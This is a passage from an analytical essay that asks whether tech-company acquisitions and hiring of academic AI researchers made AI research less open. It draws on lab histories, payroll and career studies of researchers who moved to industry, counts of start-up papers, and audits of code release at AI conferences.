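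Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained the policy in a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. Liang thought that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that the real advantage is a team that keeps learning. By this reasoning, a company that publishes loses little and finds it easier to attract engineers, who like seeing others build on their work. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models because it rents out computing, and people who adopt the models often need somewhere to run them. Both companies still keep most of their training data private and, like Meta, score poorly on transparency.

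Some Chinese companies are also closer comparisons for university spin-outs than Meta or OpenAI. Zhipu came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019. It raised money from investors and then sold shares to the public instead of selling itself to a larger company, and it has released the weights of powerful models. SenseTime, which a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong founded with members of the university's laboratory, also stayed independent. Cottier and colleagues found that most Chinese companies' papers up to 2023 attracted few citations per author, but SenseTime's attracted 37, compared with 26 for Microsoft and 47 for DeepMind. Academic founders can evidently keep publishing influential work at their own companies. But these companies had never led the world in language models, so they had less to lose by sharing their work.

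The Chinese government could change this with the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026, which cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Earlier releases would therefore stay available, but a company with a new model in a restricted category might need a licence before sharing the weights abroad, regardless of who owned the laboratory.

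### The argument from comparison

| Laboratory | Origin | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google bought it in 2014 | Detailed papers, with code and weights for some projects | Delayed and blocked papers |
| Google Brain | Google built it, and the DNNresearch founders joined | Detailed papers and much code | From February 2023, papers only after Google has used the work in products |
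| OpenAI | Independent non-profit, later with a profit-making company | Detailed papers, but no weights for GPT-3 | Almost nothing on how it trains its best models, and some weaker open-weight models |
| FAIR | Meta built it by hiring | Papers, code and weights | Little change until 2025, then extra review of papers, while Meta kept its best models closed |
| Apple | Hiring and small purchases | Papers from 2016 | Papers and some open models, but private weights for its products |
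| DeepSeek | A hedge fund founded it in 2023 | Did not exist | Papers and weights |

A laboratory can become secretive without being bought. OpenAI became more secretive than DeepMind and began withholding model weights earlier. Google Brain and Anthropic are other examples.

Laboratories can also stay open for a long time under corporate ownership. DeepMind had nine fairly open years under Google, and FAIR, which Meta built itself, had more than eleven. FAIR was the more open of the two, but this may only reflect how each group started, rather than any harm from acquisition. DeepMind was secretive before Google bought it, and FAIR's founders came straight from universities.

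The timing of the changes fits competition better than ownership. Google and OpenAI both tightened their policies in February and March 2023, within four months of ChatGPT's release, although Google had owned its laboratories for years and OpenAI had never been bought. But competition can't have been enough by itself, because Meta faced it too and stayed open for two more years. The difference is explained by whether a company was selling the models it would be giving away. Meta wasn't, but OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 when it withheld the model's weights in 2020. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, since it sells access to models that it also gives away, though it charges very little and may gain more from attention and recruits than it loses in sales.

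Cottier and colleagues offer a rough check on how much each laboratory contributed to the field. They traced who had invented the techniques in the ten largest language models that companies had publicly documented by June 2023. Google's laboratories other than DeepMind came first. OpenAI's inventions appeared about a third as often, followed by those of Meta and DeepMind. The laboratories that were never bought thus contributed at least as much public knowledge as DeepMind, the most famous of those that were. However, one of Google's most widely used techniques, layer normalisation, came from a paper that Hinton wrote with two Toronto researchers, and it is credited to Google partly because Google had bought DNNresearch.

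This overlap is a problem for the whole comparison, which needs laboratories that the purchases did not affect. OpenAI was affected, since Musk wanted it as a counterweight to Google and it hired one of DNNresearch's founders. If the purchases helped to start the race, they may have made every laboratory more secretive, bought or not, and comparing the two groups would then hide the effect. There are also only a handful of cases, and the companies' decisions in 2023 were hardly independent, because they watch each other closely and hire each other's staff.

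Those who think the purchases mattered can also argue that the damage was already done by 2023. Purchases and hiring had moved many of the best researchers from universities, which have little commercial reason to block a paper, to companies that could change their rules and block one whenever it suited them. On this view, DeepMind's nine years of openness under Google don't justify the sale, because Google could have ended that openness at any time.

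The argument is convincing about academics' move into companies in general, but it implies that acquisitions played only a small part in that move. Far more academics moved through direct hiring than through acquisitions. FAIR and OpenAI both recruited academics without buying their companies. Google could have hired many of the same people and imposed the same rules on them in 2023 even if it had never bought a start-up.

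It also assumes that these researchers would otherwise have done similar work in the open. Some would have, but no university could have paid to train GPT-4. Zhipu shows that a university group can raise that much money without selling itself to a technology giant, though it then has investors who expect a return. Companies also picked up academic habits from the people they hired, as Apple did in 2016. Comparing laboratories can't establish the net effect, because every laboratory compared already belonged to an organisation that could stop its researchers from publishing.

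## Studies that follow researchers from university to company

A researcher who leaves a university for a company keeps the same skills but comes under the company's publication rules. Several teams have followed thousands of these researchers and counted what they produced before and after the move. The studies cover ordinary hiring much better than acquisitions, but they show how much less a typical researcher publishes after moving, which histories of laboratories can't.

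### How difference-in-differences works

Researchers publish more or less as they age and as their field grows or shrinks, so comparing movers' output before and after the move doesn't isolate the move's effect. Difference-in-differences allows for this by subtracting the change in output among similar researchers who did not move to a company.

In an invented example, a group of movers wrote 4 papers a year each at their universities and 3 a year at their companies. Over the same period, similar researchers who remained academics went from 5 papers a year to 6. The estimated effect of moving is:

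(3 − 4) − (6 − 5) = −2 papers a year

If the movers had gained a paper a year, as the academics did, they would have reached 5. They wrote 3, which is 40% fewer. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of only 25%, from 4 to 3.

The two groups can start at different levels, but the method works only if they would have changed in the same way had nobody moved. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups were changing in parallel before the move. When the groups start at different levels, the estimate also depends on whether "in the same way" means by the same number of papers or by the same percentage. The academics in the example gained 20%. The same percentage gain would have taken the movers to 4.8 papers instead of 5, so the estimated loss would be 37.5%.

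Researchers who move to companies can lose interest in publishing even if their earlier publication histories parallel those of researchers who stay. In the publication data, someone who takes a company job because they are tired of writing papers looks exactly like someone whose company blocks papers.

### Evidence from payroll records

Akcigit and colleagues have the best data on this question because they use US census records, which draw on employers' payroll reports and show where people work whether or not they publish. Most earlier studies inferred people's employers from the affiliations on their papers, so they lost track of anyone who stopped publishing. Of the AI researchers in the census records, 48% worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019.

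To measure the effect of leaving, the team compared academics who went to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who changed university. People who change jobs may be more ambitious or less happy than people who stay put, and this comparison removes any such difference that all job-changers share. The estimates also compare people of the same age and main field in the same year. The sample includes only people who had worked in a university for four years before the move, and those who went to industry had to remain outside universities for four years. The team dropped the year just before the move, when people may be busy looking for a job.

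Three years after moving to industry, researchers were writing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and receiving 530% more patents.

The patent figure sounds enormous because the movers started from almost nothing. Before leaving, they averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years. A 530% increase takes that to about 0.38, or one every two and a half years. Meanwhile a 65% fall from their earlier average of 2.09 papers is a loss of about 1.4 papers a year. The typical mover therefore gave up roughly four papers for each extra patent. Akcigit's team interprets the results as a shift from open science to proprietary invention, which seems right as far as it goes, but patents replaced only a small part of the lost papers. (A patent is also a public document, though it lets the owner stop others from using the invention.)

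Many movers stopped publishing. Before the move, 65% published at least one paper in a given year. Three years later, that share had fallen by 30 percentage points relative to the comparison group. If the comparison group's share stayed constant, about 35% of movers were still publishing, and they wrote around a third fewer papers each. More than half of the decline in papers therefore came from people who published nothing that year. Some may have had papers blocked, but many had probably taken jobs that didn't involve publishable research. The payroll records identify the employer but not the person's role.

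The main weakness is the comparison group. Before moving, academics who changed university published 3.39 papers a year, compared with 2.09 for those who left for industry. Their output had followed similar trends, so the difference doesn't invalidate the estimate. But a department that recruits a professor from elsewhere usually wants someone productive, and may offer more money and less teaching. If changing university raises output, the 65% partly reflects the benefits of a better academic job.

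The study counts hospitals as industry, and researchers over 45 who left universities often went into healthcare, so some of the moves have little to do with Google's publication rules. The paper opens with the sale of DNNresearch, but that sale can't be among the moves it measures because the records cover US employers, and Hinton and his students had been working in Canada.

### What companies pay

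The same records show that top pay in industry and universities has diverged. In 2001 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year, and by 2021 they earned $1.94 million. Over the same period, pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised stock options, so the real gap is probably wider.

Among researchers outside the top 1%, pay rose 63% more for those who left academia than for those who changed university. The equivalent figure for scientists in all fields was 23%.

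The 23% premium is close to Stern's estimate of the pay young biologists gave up for jobs with more scientific freedom, so it may be roughly the normal premium for leaving academic science. The much larger premium in AI is harder to explain as compensation for lost freedom, since AI researchers have no obvious reason to value publishing so much more than chemists do. Competition for scarce skills is a better explanation. It should also have given the researchers enough bargaining power to insist on publishing, but most of them evidently didn't insist or didn't want to.

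### Computer scientists at six large companies

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar result using different data. They matched researchers who had published at 89 computer science conferences with their profiles on a professional networking site, which gave them career histories for about 150,000 people worldwide. They defined "top firms" as Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so their results apply much more directly to the companies that bought AI start-ups.

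These six companies have hired a growing share of new researchers. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, about 5% worked at one of them three years later, while 26% had tenure-track posts, the university jobs that can become permanent. Among those who finished in 2020, 11% worked at one of the companies three years later and 15% had tenure-track posts.

The team compared people whose first move was to one of the six with people whose first move was to a tenure-track post, from five years before the move to five years after. The table shows how the publication gap grew, alongside the payroll study's estimates. Both studies measure the loss against the comparison group, but they calculate the percentages from different baselines. The payroll percentages are shares of what the movers would have published if they had followed the comparison group's path, while those of Miserocchi's team are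 shares of what the movers published in the year before the move.

| Years after the move | Akcigit and colleagues, all papers | Miserocchi and colleagues, all papers | Miserocchi and colleagues, AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% fewer | 9% fewer | 5% fewer |
| 1 | 49% fewer | 34% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 2 | 59% fewer | 47% fewer | 37% fewer |
| 3 | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 40% fewer |
| 4 | not measured | 55% fewer | 43% fewer |
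| 5 | not measured | 57% fewer | 46% fewer |

The decline is gradual, probably because papers take months to write and review, so some of what researchers publish in their first year at a company is work they did at the university. The same delay would apply to an acquired group. A burst of papers in the year after a purchase is therefore weak evidence that the buyer allows open research.

The number of AI papers fell less than the number of other computer science papers, which was down by about 65% after five years. The companies seem to have been more willing to publish in AI, or more interested in having their staff work on it.

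Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers are missing each year because researchers chose top firms over academic posts. They warn that this could be too high or too low because future company recruits, especially in AI, were publishing more and more in the years before they moved. The estimate exaggerates the loss if they were making a special effort to get hired, since their output would have dropped back anyway, and understates it if their output would have kept rising.

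A temporary effort to publish before the move could make the later decline look much larger. Future recruits averaged 0.495 conference papers each in the year before the move, and the estimated loss five years later is 0.282, or 57%. This leaves 0.213 papers if the comparison group's output is treated as constant. If recruits would have written only 0.40 papers without the special effort, the loss would be 0.187. Even with this large adjustment, the decline is still a substantial 47%.

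The count of missing papers is best treated as an upper estimate for two other reasons. Tenure-track researchers have to publish to keep their jobs, so they're an unusually productive comparison group. Leading conferences also accept a limited number of papers, so if a company researcher doesn't submit one, someone else's may be accepted instead. The field loses that researcher's ideas, but the total number of published papers may hardly change.

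### Papers as a way to get hired

Researchers have a reason to publish more before a move if papers help them get company jobs. Miserocchi's team tested whether papers help using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes accepted papers, rejected papers and reviewers' scores public.

The team studied nearly 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and were not already at a top firm. About a third had a paper accepted. Comparing the two groups directly would be unfair because the accepted papers were better. Their most common review score averaged 6.3 out of 10, against 4.0 for the rejected papers. The team therefore gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones, until the groups matched on this score, age, education and work history, among other things. For borderline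 papers, acceptance depends heavily on the judgement of whoever handles them. When another top conference had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of those that the first had accepted.

Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. Among these early-career authors, the effect lasted only for men, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track post instead. Even after the weighting, accepted papers had slightly higher average scores (6.5 against 6.2), so better work may explain a little of the effect.

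This is good evidence that the companies use public papers to decide whom to hire. Researchers who want these jobs therefore have a reason to publish that weakens once they are hired, so their output would probably fall somewhat even at a company that approved every paper. The ICLR comparison measures how a paper affects a career, so it can't show how large that drop would be.

It also suggests that a company can keep its own staff's work private and still benefit from other people's openness, because it can use their published papers to choose recruits. If students could no longer publish, companies would find it harder to tell which of them were good researchers.

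### Citations and novelty

People who joined the six companies published fewer papers, but by one measure their AI papers were better. Their chance of writing an AI paper that ranked in the top tenth by citations rose by about 0.4 percentage points, from only 0.8% a year. Across all their computer science work, though, they were about 11 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year that anyone cited within three years.

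Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, looked at citations over a longer period. They identified 4,751 researchers who had moved from a university to a company and matched each with a similar academic who stayed. They gave each academic who stayed an artificial moving date, at the same point in their career as the matched researcher's real move.

They then ranked everyone by the citations they received each year. On average, the movers ended up 5 percentage points higher than their counterparts. When they let the estimate vary over time, the movers gained 8 points at first and then lost 0.7 points a year, so the advantage would disappear after just over a decade.

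The team knew where people worked only from the affiliations on their papers, so movers who stopped publishing disappeared from the data. Payroll records show that many movers do stop. The citation gain therefore describes people who kept publishing, perhaps often at laboratories that encouraged it. It doesn't measure the effect of joining a company in general.

In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki and Hain worked with new co-authors and a different database, and found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved to companies. This is less favorable than the 2021 result, although the advantage found then was already fading.

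Companies' choice of recruits could produce part of this decline. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a model built on nearly seven million papers. In it, very highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The figure compares two extremes, but it shows how strongly companies prefer highly cited researchers early in their careers. Some people have a brilliant year partly through luck. If a company hires them because of it, their later work will tend to look less impressive wherever they work. Matching movers with academics who had similar records over several years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

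### The students who stayed behind

A professor's departure can also affect people who never work for a company. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left their universities wholly or partly between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups. Gofman and Jin also studied 504 graduates of 84 North American universities who later founded AI companies.

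Universities that lost more tenured AI professors later produced fewer AI founders. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders among students who graduated four to six years later. Those who did start companies raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, presumably because the students had already learned from the professor.

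Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. A local slump is unlikely to be the cause, because 87% of the founders set up their companies in a different city from their university. The number of other software start-ups didn't fall, and the universities didn't attract fewer PhD students with prestigious fellowships, so they weren't simply in decline. The effect also wasn't strongest among students the departing professors had taught, as it should have been if those professors had hired the best students themselves.

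Start-ups are only loosely related to papers and code, and the 5% effect is modest. But the finding is relevant to openness because much of the field's knowledge was already public during these years. Students could read the papers, download the software and take free courses online. Losing a professor still mattered, especially when the professor worked on deep learning, the newest part of the field, which suggests that public material wasn't enough. A company that hires a professor and lets them publish everything may still deprive students of the knowledge that the professor passed on in person.

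The 211 departures include people who kept part of their university job, so the main result can't show whether dual affiliation does less harm than leaving completely.

### A rough calculation for the whole field

The figures from Akcigit and colleagues also give a rough measure of how much industry publishes for its size. Between about 2001 and 2019, industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% to 68%, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Dividing each sector's share of papers by its share of researchers gives its output per person relative to the field average, which equals 1.

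- In 2001, industry's figure was 27/48, or 0.56, and academia's was 73/52, or 1.40. Industry's output per researcher was therefore 0.56/1.40, or about 0.40 of academia's.
- In 2019, industry's figure was 32/68, or 0.47, and academia's was 68/32, or 2.13. The ratio had fallen to about 0.22.

If industry's relative output had stayed at 0.40, its larger workforce would have produced about 46% of AI papers in 2019 instead of 32%.

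The calculation assumes that each paper belongs to either industry or academia, although many have authors from both. It also assumes that the shares of papers and people describe the same population, but the employment figures cover only researchers whom the team could find in US records. The definition of a researcher matters most, because it includes anyone who has published, mainly in AI, from their first paper onwards. A person who wrote two papers as a student and then spent ten years as a software engineer still counts as an AI researcher. As companies hired more such people, their output per head would have fallen even if their research laboratories were as open as before. The ratio could also have fallen because academics began to write more.

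The drop from 0.40 to 0.22 shows that industry employed most of the field's trained researchers by 2019 but produced less than a third of its papers. For the reasons above, it doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

### Publishing less in the open years

Almost all of this evidence predates ChatGPT. The payroll data end in 2021. Miserocchi and colleagues' data run to 2023, but they counted a move only if they could follow the person for five years afterwards, so their comparison includes no moves after 2018.

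Researchers who joined companies in those years published much less, even though DeepMind was publishing its methods in *Nature* and FAIR was giving away code. The restrictions of 2023 and later can't explain this earlier decline, and a company's reputation for openness is a poor guide to what a typical recruit will publish. FAIR and DeepMind were famous because their staff wrote papers, but many other researchers who moved to companies joined product teams, which didn't expect them to write papers and so had no need to block publication.

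Researchers who move to a company may now publish fewer papers as a result than those who moved in the past, because some laboratories delay or refuse publication. Measuring this effect will take several years, since studies of this kind need to follow researchers long after they move.

### People who came with the company

All these researchers chose their new employer, but the staff of an acquired start-up usually don't. The founders and main investors negotiate the sale, and everyone else learns who the new owner is when it's settled. This makes acquisitions useful to study, because there is much less reason to suspect that people changed employer because they had already lost interest in publishing.

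In *Predictable Exodus* (2019), Daniel Kim, then a doctoral student at MIT, used this feature of acquisitions to study departures. He examined roughly 4,000 purchases of American high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011. The data covered 300,000 start-up employees, excluding founders, and about two million people the same buyers hired in the ordinary way in the same year.

Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that a third of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. The difference shrank in later years as fewer workers who disliked the new employer remained. It was larger among high earners, whom the buyer presumably most wanted to keep.

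Kim gives the example of Dialpad, an internet-calling company that Yahoo bought in 2005 largely for its engineers. Almost all of its 40 employees joined Yahoo, but more than 70% of them left within three years despite financial incentives to stay. They found Yahoo too bureaucratic. Kim could partly predict such departures, because acquired staff were more likely to leave if employees who left the start-up before the sale had tended to join other young companies.

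DNNresearch doesn't fit this pattern because its three members ran the auction and chose Google themselves. Kim's results apply better to DeepMind's ordinary employees in 2014, who had joined an independent start-up and then found themselves working for Google. Any study of how their publishing changed would also have to follow the people who left, because those who stayed may have been the ones who minded Google's rules least.

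Kim's review of earlier work mentions several studies in which buyers produced more innovations after acquisitions, and others, including Kapoor and Lim (2007) and Seru (2014), in which the acquired companies produced fewer. These findings can both be true, because if the acquired engineers start filing patents in the buyer's name, the start-up's count falls and the buyer's rises even if the engineers invent as much as before. To find out whether an acquisition reduces invention, a study would have to follow the individual inventors or count all patents in the technology, whoever files them.

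Even clear evidence of how acquisitions affect patents wouldn't settle how they affect openness. In Akcigit's study, researchers who moved from universities to companies received more patents but published far fewer papers, so a buyer could raise a team's patent count while reducing its publications.

None of these studies counts the papers of acquired AI teams. Such a study could compare the staff of acquired and independent start-ups, using payroll records to track anyone who stopped publishing or left. But buyers don't choose start-ups at random. They may prefer those whose research is closest to a product, and those start-ups would have become more secretive anyway. Many of the university spin-outs were also tiny. DNNresearch had only three people, so one person's decision to leave or change subject could look like an effect of the sale.

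## Counts of papers and audits of code release

Studies of individual researchers measure how much less they tend to publish after joining a company, while counts of the whole field's output track what is still made public and who releases it. None of these counts separates teams a company bought from people it hired, so none can isolate the effect of an acquisition. But if companies as a group became more secretive as they took on more of the field's researchers, the counts should show it.

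### A few companies write most of the papers

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his co-authors posted a preprint on AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. In 2015 he had been the first to question publicly why the unicorn Theranos, a blood-testing company later exposed as a fraud, had so little peer-reviewed research. Celina Zhao described the new study in *Science*, and the Roughly Daily blog post *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints much of her article.

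The team identified 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for their journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints. They counted a publication only if someone from the company was its first or last author, because those positions usually go to the people who did or directed most of the work. They found 2,077 publications, of which 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had no such publications. In 2025 the group accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers.

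Citations were even more concentrated. The top 5% of the companies (about 16) received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which employs roughly 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more of the papers counted.

Ioannidis finds this paradoxical in an industry that promises to transform science. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, thinks it is unsurprising, since "the company's job is to advance money". Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas adds a reason that the economic models of publishing omit. A drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it safely, but AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Abdalla doubts that anyone pays to use them.

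The study misses a lot of what start-ups release. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Zhao that many companies now announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, which the team did not count. A company could release a powerful model's weights with a long technical report and still appear in the study as never having published.

Google, Meta and the other large buyers of AI start-ups are also missing, because they are publicly traded. The best available figures for them come from Cottier and colleagues, who counted papers from 2010 to 2023.

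| Company | Papers, 2010–2023 | Average citations |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Google's total is almost five times that of all 317 unicorns. The two studies cover different years and use different rules, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that Google wrote nearly one in seven of the industry's AI papers and received most of the citations. Without Google, the average company paper had 41 citations, less than half the average with Google included but still well above the university average of 17. The medians were much closer, at 5 and 3, so a few highly cited papers account for most of companies' apparent advantage.

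Industry research output is concentrated in so few companies that one company's publication policy can noticeably change what the whole industry contributes. When Google tightened its publication rules in 2023, the change affected a large part of the corporate research that other people used.

The unicorn figures also suggest comparing acquired spin-outs with independent start-ups rather than university laboratories, because a university spin-out that turns down an offer remains a start-up. Most of the successful AI start-ups in this study published nothing. DeepMind published little in its first three years and hundreds of papers under Google, so a sale to a large research-oriented company may have led some spin-outs to publish more. The comparison with unicorns is rough, because many of them sell software and may never have had any research to publish.

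### More open code from 2014 to 2024

A count of papers gives the same credit to one with complete code as to one with a vague description. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text of 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. For the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the model checked for seven things that help other people repeat the work:

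- a link to the code
- a public dataset
- how the researchers divided the data between training and testing
- an outline of the algorithm
- the hardware
- the software versions
- the settings of the experiment

When the team checked 160 papers by hand, the model had been right about the code in 93% of them.

The share of papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share using a public dataset rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Published research became much more open in the same years that companies bought DeepMind and the Oxford spin-outs and hired academics in large numbers.

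For three early conferences, held in 2014 and 2016, the team gives separate figures by type of author. Academic papers shared code 10.9% of the time, and papers with a company author 9.9%. Sharing code was therefore already uncommon in academia when professors joined companies in those years.

Conferences later started to ask authors for these details. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist in 2019. Joelle Pineau, who worked at both McGill and FAIR, was the main author of the report on its reproducibility programme. But authors were already becoming more open before the checklists, which don't seem to have caused the improvement. Coakley and colleagues compared trends in seven items at five conferences before and after the checklists came in. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, about as many as chance would produce.

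Coakley and colleagues also estimate how many of the papers' findings other researchers could reproduce. They borrow two success rates from an earlier study that actually tried to repeat experiments. The rate was 86% for papers with open code and public data, and 33% for papers with public data but no code. For 2024 the calculation is:

- Code and data: 64% × 0.86 = 55%
- Data only: 27% × 0.33 = 9%
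- Total: 64%

The remaining 9% of papers used private data and add nothing to the total. The same sum for 2014 is 11% × 0.86 plus 57% × 0.33, or 28%.

The success rates come from very few papers. The 86% is six out of seven, and the 33% is five out of 15. If one more of those seven papers had failed, the first rate would have been 71% and the estimate for 2024 about 55%. The calculation also assumes that a paper with code was as easy to reproduce in 2024 as in 2014, although some recent experiments need computing power that few universities have. The increase in shared code is much better established than the estimate of how many papers could be reproduced.

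### Companies and universities compared

Coakley and colleagues compared how often academic and industry papers documented each of the seven items at each conference in each year. Academic papers documented the item more often in 177 comparisons and industry papers in 200, with one tie. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. But academic papers led in more of the comparisons up to 2017, and industry papers led in more from 2018 onwards.

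The comparison treats naming the hardware as equal to releasing the code and ignores how far ahead the leading group was, so it doesn't show that companies became the more open group in the way that matters most. In the detailed results for 2022–2024, academic papers still led on open code at almost every conference, while industry papers usually led on using public datasets and explaining how they divided the data. These results fit the economic theory quite well, because a company gives away nothing by saying that it tested a method on a well-known public dataset, but its code could save a competitor months of work.

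A smaller study of AI in healthcare found a similar split. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) examined about 2,600 papers from 2018 to 2024. Papers written only by companies shared code slightly less often than academic or joint papers, but they mentioned public datasets most often. The second result arose because the team classed research hospitals as academic, and hospitals have patient records that they can't publish.

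Another problem is that Coakley and colleagues counted any paper with at least one company author as an industry paper, even one by five professors and one Google employee. Of the 400 papers they used to develop the method, 69 had a company author, and only 11 of those had no academic author. The study therefore mostly compares universities working alone with universities working with companies. When a joint paper comes with code, a PhD student may have written and released it.

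### Did code sharing fall in 2025?

A second audit, *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), studied 55,377 papers from five conferences between 2021 and 2025 and reported that the trend reversed in 2025, when code sharing fell. Three of the conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) were also in the first audit. The other two, CVPR and ICCV, specialise in computer vision.

They also used a stricter test. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as open if it mentioned a link to its code, without checking the link. Hicsonmez and colleagues extracted the links from each paper, had a language model choose the one most likely to lead to the authors' own code, tried to download whatever was there, and had the model inspect the files. Their counts for 2024 show how much this matters. Out of every 100 papers:

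- 80 had a link that the model took for the authors' code
- 61 had a code repository that the program could download
- 49 had code for training or testing the model in it
- 22 had trained weights

Some of the broken links probably led to pages that had moved, and some repositories contained only a short description. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention pages still marked "code coming soon" more than a year later. The other audit's 69% for 2024 lies between the share of papers with a link and the share with code that anyone can download, and is best understood as the share of authors who said they were releasing code.

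The table gives percentages calculated from the yearly counts of Hicsonmez and colleagues. The earlier year is 2024, except for ICCV, which takes place every two years.

| Conference, and month in 2025 | Any code, earlier year | Any code, 2025 | Training code, earlier year | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, April | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| CVPR, June | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICML, July | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
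| ICCV, October | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| NeurIPS, December | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

The share of papers releasing any code, the main measure used by Hicsonmez and colleagues, didn't change at two of the five conferences, although they describe a marked decline at all five. The evidence of a decline is stronger for training code. The share of papers releasing it fell at every conference, and across the four held in both years it went from 45% to 40%. Training code is also more useful than testing code, which lets people run a finished model but doesn't show how the researchers made it.

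Part of the fall may come from the date of the audit. The team collected its citation figures in January 2026. If it looked for code at about the same time, authors at the December conference had had only a few weeks to tidy up and post their code, while authors from 2021 had had years. The two conferences held latest in 2025 do show by far the largest falls in training code. At NeurIPS, the number of links that failed to download rose from 858 to 2,067, which would make sense if many authors had added a link before uploading any code. The model may also have picked the wrong link more often that year. Repeating the audit on the same papers in 2027 would show how much of the decline was due to delay.

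The two audits are compatible, since one stops in 2024 and the other finds the drop in 2025. Both are consistent with a long rise that had levelled off by about 2024. A real fall after that is possible but not yet certain.

Even if it is real, this study can't show that companies caused it, because Hicsonmez and colleagues didn't separate company papers from academic ones. They list three common reasons for missing code: the authors had no time to clean it up, the person who wrote it left, or their company refused. They reject the first two as excuses. They are more lenient about the third, and say that companies usually compromise by releasing the weights and the code for running the model but not the code for training it. Academics, by contrast, are expected to release everything. Two of the three authors work at Valeo.ai, a car-parts maker's research laboratory, so this account of the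 double standard comes partly from inside industry.

### What people can do with the code

A repository that contains code may still be of little use. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to run the code of 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for only 48.3% of them. Houssard's study of papers with code found that company teams documented their code better. Among popular projects, those with at least one company author averaged about 29 contributors after release, compared with about 17 for purely academic ones. But companies did not maintain their code noticeably better, and academic teams answered users' questions somewhat faster, so companies seem to put their extra effort into presentation.

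Houssard examined whether academics were adopting industry's habits. About 80% of the papers in the sample came from academic teams, 15% from mixed teams and 5% from companies alone. The mixed teams behaved more like companies in several respects. Only 14.3% of their papers were formally published, about halfway between the rates for purely academic and company teams. They also took slightly longer to publish, although the difference could be due to chance. Universities working alone kept their own habits, so any convergence happened mainly through collaboration. It is hard to tell whether company partners changed the academics' behaviour or whether academics who already cared less about journals were more likely to work with companies.

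Research can also be repeatable without released code. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe how the researcher Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at their code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the authors helped. Clear writing was the best predictor of success. A company that keeps its code private but explains its method properly, as Google did with distillation, may therefore give outsiders more than one that releases unexplained code. The higher success rate with authors' help suggests that openness also depends on whether researchers have the time and permission to answer emails.

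### The papers that nobody can audit

Both audits cover only published papers, so a company that never publishes its most valuable research does not score lower for it and may score higher.

Suppose a laboratory writes 100 papers a year. Forty contain something rivals would like to know, and it releases code with 10 of them. The other 60 are commercially harmless, and it releases code with 45 of them. An audit finds code for 55 of the 100 papers. The next year the laboratory stops publishing the 40 valuable papers and changes nothing else. The audit now finds code for 45 of 60 papers, so the score rises from 55% to 75%, even though outsiders have lost 40 papers and 10 sets of code.

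The numbers are invented, but companies have restricted publication. Semafor reported in 2024 that leading AI companies had told some staff to stop publishing, and DeepMind's embargo applied to the papers that competitors most wanted to read. The audits eventually include delayed papers but never blocked ones.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that selection may explain their results. Industry's share of conference papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. They think the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work, written by people with academic habits on subjects where the code no longer gives the company an advantage.

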